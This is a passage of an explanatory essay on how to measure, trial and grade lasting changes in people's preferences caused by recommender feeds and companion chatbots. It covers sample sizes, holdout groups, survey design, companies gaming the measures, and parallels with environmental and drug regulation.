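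Chee and colleagues tested this with real film ratings and an assumed rule for how tastes change. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated any aspect of it "severe". For science fiction, a recommender that allowed for changing tastes ended up with an 81% chance of a click and a 3.7% chance of harm, compared with 75% and 5.4% for one that treated tastes as fixed. They also report an improvement of up to 77%, but that is relative to random recommendations, which are easier to beat.

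A company could therefore truthfully say that its training penalises harm even when the penalty has no effect. An assessor should ask whether the simulated users' tastes can change at all. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach's *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* simulates film, music and shopping recommenders over many rounds, but its users pick at random from a list of 30 items, so their tastes can't change. The simulation can show whether popular items crowd out obscure ones, which was its purpose, but not whether anyone's wants have shifted.

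### Switching a feed on and off

Finding out whether what real people want drifts over time requires a trial. While it runs, people with different feeds behave differently partly because they are seeing different things. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google dealt with this problem when it studied whether people learn to ignore ads. After showing two groups different ads for months, the researchers showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned earlier.

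Waiting until the end is slow, so Google added a second comparison. Each day it picked new people at random from those who normally saw the old ads and showed them the new ones for that day only. These people and the long-term group saw the same ads that day, so a difference between them showed how much the long-term group had changed by then. Across ten changes to Google's ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, as the retention model predicts. Google also found strong long-term effects on phones and cut the number of mobile ads by about half over two years.

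Studies of feeds need an extra precaution because a recommender stores data about each user that affects what it shows later. This apparently happened in the sleep-reminder trial by Luo and colleagues after at most one boosted reminder per person. Two groups with the same ranking software would still see different videos if the stored data about them differed. To prevent this, researchers would need to erase both groups' histories or show everyone the same fixed selection.

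A full trial could last a year and have four groups. One would have the feed throughout, one never, one only for the first six months and one only for the last six. Comparing the first-half group with the group that never had the feed would show how much of any shift remains six months after the feed is removed. Comparing the full-year group with the second-half group would show whether the earlier six months added anything.

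### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the shift, d, in standard deviations:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The table applies this to the earlier example, with a daily push of 0.01 and a retention of 0.98, for people who use the feed for 49 days and then stop.

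| When researchers measure | Shift | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 0.01 | 157,000 |
| After 7 days | 0.066 | 3,600 |
| After 49 days | 0.314 | 159 |
| 30 days after stopping | 0.171 | 530 |
| 114 days after stopping | 0.031 | 15,900 |

A seven-week trial needs about a thousandth as many people as a one-day trial because the shift has had time to grow. The follow-up needs more people than the seven-week trial because the shift is fading. A company that recruited 159 people per group would probably not detect the shift four months after participants stopped, and might report that it had gone when the trial was too small to detect it.

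Asking everyone the same questions at the start helps. If people's first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answers roughly halves the number needed. Other problems increase it:

- If 30% of people drop out, a trial that needs 159 per group must recruit 227. More recruits don't help if the people who change most are also the likeliest to leave. Suppose half the users shift by 0.628 and the rest not at all, and 40% of the first half drop out but only 20% of the second. The measured shift falls from 0.314 to 0.27.
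- Some people never receive what the trial is testing. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, 18.5% of the treatment group got a sleep reminder, and so did 2.3% of the control group. If only the reminder matters, the average effect is 16% of the effect on someone who gets it, and the trial needs about 38 times as many people.
- People influence each other. If Ruth tells her sister about kitchens every week, the sister may change too, even if she is in the group without the app. Researchers can assign whole circles of friends together, but friends resemble each other, so each extra friend adds less information. With circles of 50 and a correlation of 0.02 between friends' answers, the sample has to double.

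Averages also hide people who change a lot. If one user in twenty shifts by one standard deviation and nobody else moves, the average shift is 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial needs about 6,300 people per group to detect it. Li and colleagues warn that subgroup analyses can be unreliable unless planned well, so researchers should choose the subgroups before they see the results.

Large platforms could easily run trials of this size. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, states that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run over 100,000. But a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and companies estimate longer-term effects by extrapolating from the results.

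The experts thought that short tests usually work for business decisions, since a change that raises use in the short run seldom lowers it in the long run. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. In one exception, Facebook removed some quality checks from one group's ranking, and those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A grade also requires the size of the effect as well as its direction, because one feed may end up with 25 times the effect of another that pushes people the same way.

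The experts said that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on the number of daily users. That corresponds to a daily retention of about 0.977, close to the highest value in the earlier examples, though it again describes use rather than wants. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment.

Platforms such as Facebook already keep a "holdout" group of users out of all their experiments to measure the combined effect of many changes, according to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. A regulator could require a company to ask these people, and a matching sample of ordinary users, how they would most like to spend a free evening. This would compare the current feed with an older one rather than with no feed, but it would capture changes that no single experiment tests.

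Outside researchers have much less access than the company does. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. That could give them logs, but not control over who gets which feed. It would be reasonable for the company to assign the feeds and for independent researchers to choose the questions and keep the answers.

### Asking people which changes they want

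A trial that recorded only minutes of viewing couldn't distinguish Omar, who wanted his cello teacher to shape his taste, from someone whose app changed her without her noticing. Researchers could ask people at the start what they hope to want more or less of in a year. A change would then count against the system if the person had said she didn't want it, but not if she had asked for it. Many people will have no view in advance about a particular change, and for them researchers would have to rely on the comparison group and on whether their lives have got worse.

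People can also predict how their own preferences will change. For *HorizonBench* (2026), participants rated the same 52 items in seven surveys, two weeks apart, and each time forecast their later ratings. If Ruth and a friend without the app both predict that they will still love singing in December, and only Ruth is wrong, the feed is a plausible cause. If the same pattern appeared across many pairs, with the app assigned at random, it would be strong evidence that the feed caused the change.

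The measured size of an influence depends heavily on when researchers survey people. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a chatbot conversation of no more than ten minutes shifted people's rankings of their values by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and the shift then faded. That is more than the 0.314 that accumulates over seven weeks in the earlier example. Researchers who survey people straight after a session could therefore mistake a passing effect for a lasting one. The study suggests measuring people's values before they use the system, waiting before asking again, and not having the chatbot ask the questions.

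*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found shifts in moral judgements that were still there about two weeks later, though only 47 people took part in the follow-up. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions, so the questions themselves may also have an effect. The comparison group should therefore get exactly the same questions.

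People's choices can reveal more about what they want than their stated preferences do. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) let people choose whether to share their feelings with an AI or a person, and found that sharing with an AI made them more likely to choose it again. A trial of a companion chatbot could offer that choice once a month. Uptake of tools for limiting use is a similar measure. In the phone-use experiment by Allcott and colleagues, nearly a quarter of participants said at the start that they were interested in setting time limits, but 89% of those given the tool used it, so a survey alone would have badly underestimated demand.

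Some harms appear only when researchers compare a person's answers with each other. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on the total conflict that a system may cause over time between someone's everyday wants and deeper commitments. The limit would cover the version of Ruth's story in which she still says that her sister matters most but hardly ever calls, but not the original version, in which all her answers agree.

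### From measurements to grades

Ifländer and colleagues distinguish harms by how long they take to develop. A single-turn harm comes from one bad output, such as a reply that encourages someone in crisis to hurt herself. Multi-turn harms come from prolonged exposure to outputs that may each be acceptable. Long-term harms change how a person feels about and judges the world, often without her knowing. They treat the three as different in kind, though their table of harms puts the last two in one column, and they give no thresholds. Evaluators could still use the distinction to give a system separate grades for what one output can do, what builds up with use and what remains after use stops, so that a very low grade for single outputs doesn't hide a high one for accumulation.

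These criteria could set the grades:

| Criterion | Question for the assessor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How much do typical and heavy users use it, and for what? | Li and colleagues, who would demand more evidence for a personal adviser than for a tool with one task |
| Retention | How much of a shift remains a month after people stop? | Hohnhold and colleagues' method |
| Reversibility | Can people get back what they lost? | Canada's impact assessment |
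| Training objective | Over what period does the system gain from changing people? | Research on influence incentives |
| Vulnerability | Do some people change far more than the average? | Li and colleagues |
| Number of users | How many people could it affect? | The Digital Services Act |

Harm can be hard to reverse even when retention is low. Ruth's love of singing might return within two months of deleting the app, but the choir might already have given away her place. The number of users is better suited to deciding how large a trial a company must pay for than to grading how serious the harm is, since a companion app with 5,000 users can harm each of them as much as one with 50 million.

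The next table is illustrative and doesn't come from any regulator. Grades marked "provisional" are based on the criteria and on evidence that is still limited.

| System | One output | Builds up with use | Remains after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scorer | High | Low | Low |
| Music feed | Low | Low, provisional | Unknown |
| Short-video feed | Low | Medium, provisional | Unknown |
| Companion chatbot | Medium | High, provisional | Unknown |

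The loan scorer can do serious damage with one refusal, but few customers encounter it more than a few times a year. Harm could still accumulate within the lender, since Li and colleagues note that relying on similar AI recommendations in case after case may entrench an institution's bias. The last two columns don't cover this harm because they grade only changes in the people being scored.

A music feed may change which songs people like, but they can listen while they cook or drive, so it displaces fewer other activities than short videos do, which take up much more attention. On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, a typical user got about 400 recommended videos a day, watched 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spent 1.8 hours on the app.

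The companion gets the highest grade for accumulation because people confide in it, some of them are lonely, and reliance on chatbots grew during a month-long trial. A medium grade would also be reasonable because the measured effects were small.

A high grade for accumulation should require the company to run a trial, ask users what they want and look for specific losses, such as money, sleep or contact with friends. The grade shouldn't count as a finding of harm, because the shift might be welcome.

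### Precedents in environmental law and drug safety

Environmental regulators have long had to deal with harms that no single decision causes. A hundred wells may run a river dry even if each would be harmless on its own. In 1978, US federal rules on environmental reviews stated that serious effects can come from actions that are "individually minor but collectively significant". Officials removed this wording in 2020, restored it in 2022 and withdrew the rules in 2025. EU law still requires developers of large projects to consider the combined effects of their own project and others nearby.

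Small shifts could also add up across apps. If Ruth used five apps and each raised her taste for watching by 0.06 standard deviations, a rule that ignored shifts below 0.1 would pass all five, even though together they raised it by 0.3. Researchers could detect the combined shift by assigning some people to give up all five apps, but not by assigning people to use or give up just one.

Drug regulators deal with effects that develop slowly in one person. ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, covers medicines taken long term for conditions that aren't life-threatening. Regulators following it generally expect companies to have tested such a drug on about 1,500 people, with 300 to 600 of them taking it for six months and at least 100 for a year. A single-dose test would not be enough to approve a daily pill. But 100 people are enough to detect only fairly common side effects. A trial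 with 100 people in each group would reliably detect a shift in tastes only if the shift was at least about 0.4 standard deviations.

The comparison with medicines is limited because a drug stays chemically the same for decades, while a company may change its feed every week. Doctors also mostly agree on what counts as liver damage, but there is no similar agreement on whether Ruth's evenings show harm.

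### Novels, newspapers and choirs

Critics could object that these grades would cover everything that influences people. Novels change what readers want, advertisers try to do the same to customers, and Ruth's choir presumably changed her too. If a lasting shift is enough to attract a regulator's attention, even good books would come under scrutiny.

The criteria exclude most of these cases. A novel is the same for every reader and doesn't adapt to what keeps them reading, so it has no training objective to assess. The choir meets only once a week, which limits its members' exposure. A newspaper that personalises its home page and chooses its headlines by experiment is harder to classify and would probably need a provisional grade. That would be tolerable if the grade required the paper to measure its effects, but alarming if it let officials decide which articles readers see. The objection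 is therefore a good reason to keep the duties light and away from content, but a weaker reason not to measure effects.

### Gaming the measure

If a grade depends on a survey, companies have a reason to skew the answers in their favor. For example, a feed could show people clips of choirs in the week before they report how much they like singing. A company could also choose a baseline that already contains most of the influence, such as a rival app. Or it could choose a simulation that makes its product look better than it is, as the network in Carroll and colleagues' test did for the recommender that steered people most.

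Independent researchers could make this harder by choosing the dates and some of the questions without telling the company, and by recording real choices as well as answers. They should also publish their plan in advance so that nobody can drop an inconvenient outcome. A company could still train its feed on the kinds of answers that scored well in earlier surveys. That would be a success if the feed left people with the wants they had hoped to have, so the questions need to be ones where changing the answers is no easier for the company than changing the feed.

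Measurement can also become surveillance. Li and colleagues argue for collecting as little data as possible, with consent and for a limited time. A trial with a few thousand paid volunteers meets these conditions much better than a system that continuously estimates how dependent each user is.

### When the evidence comes too late

By the time a year-long trial and six months of follow-up are finished, the company will have changed the feed many times and millions of people will have used it. If regulators wait for the result, they will act only after the harm has occurred.

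Repeated measurement shortens the delay somewhat. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, argues that following people over time can reveal small shifts before they become stable patterns. Google's daily comparison has the same advantage. However, early data can't show where a shift will level off.

A better answer is to grade a system before release on what the company already knows, and to let the grade change as evidence comes in. Drug regulation again offers a model. When patients have no good treatment, EU regulators can approve a promising medicine on incomplete evidence for a year at a time, provided that the company completes its studies. For a feed, the provisional grade could work as follows:

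- An unknown counts as medium, not low as in Canada's questionnaire, so a company has less to gain from never looking.
- The grade expires after a year unless the company reports new results.
- It goes down only if a trial was large enough to rule out a shift that matters. With 800 people per group and a measured difference of zero, the margin of error is about ±0.1 standard deviations. With 159 it is about ±0.22, which would leave a medium-sized shift quite possible.
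- It goes up if researchers find a large shift that people didn't want, or one that remains months after they stop.

In the meantime, Li and colleagues suggest testing safeguards that are easy to undo. A company could ask users twice a year whether the app is changing them in ways they like, and drop the question if it annoyed people without helping anyone. A yearly review of the grade would come too late for Ruth and would mostly protect later users, but a question in June might have reached her in time.
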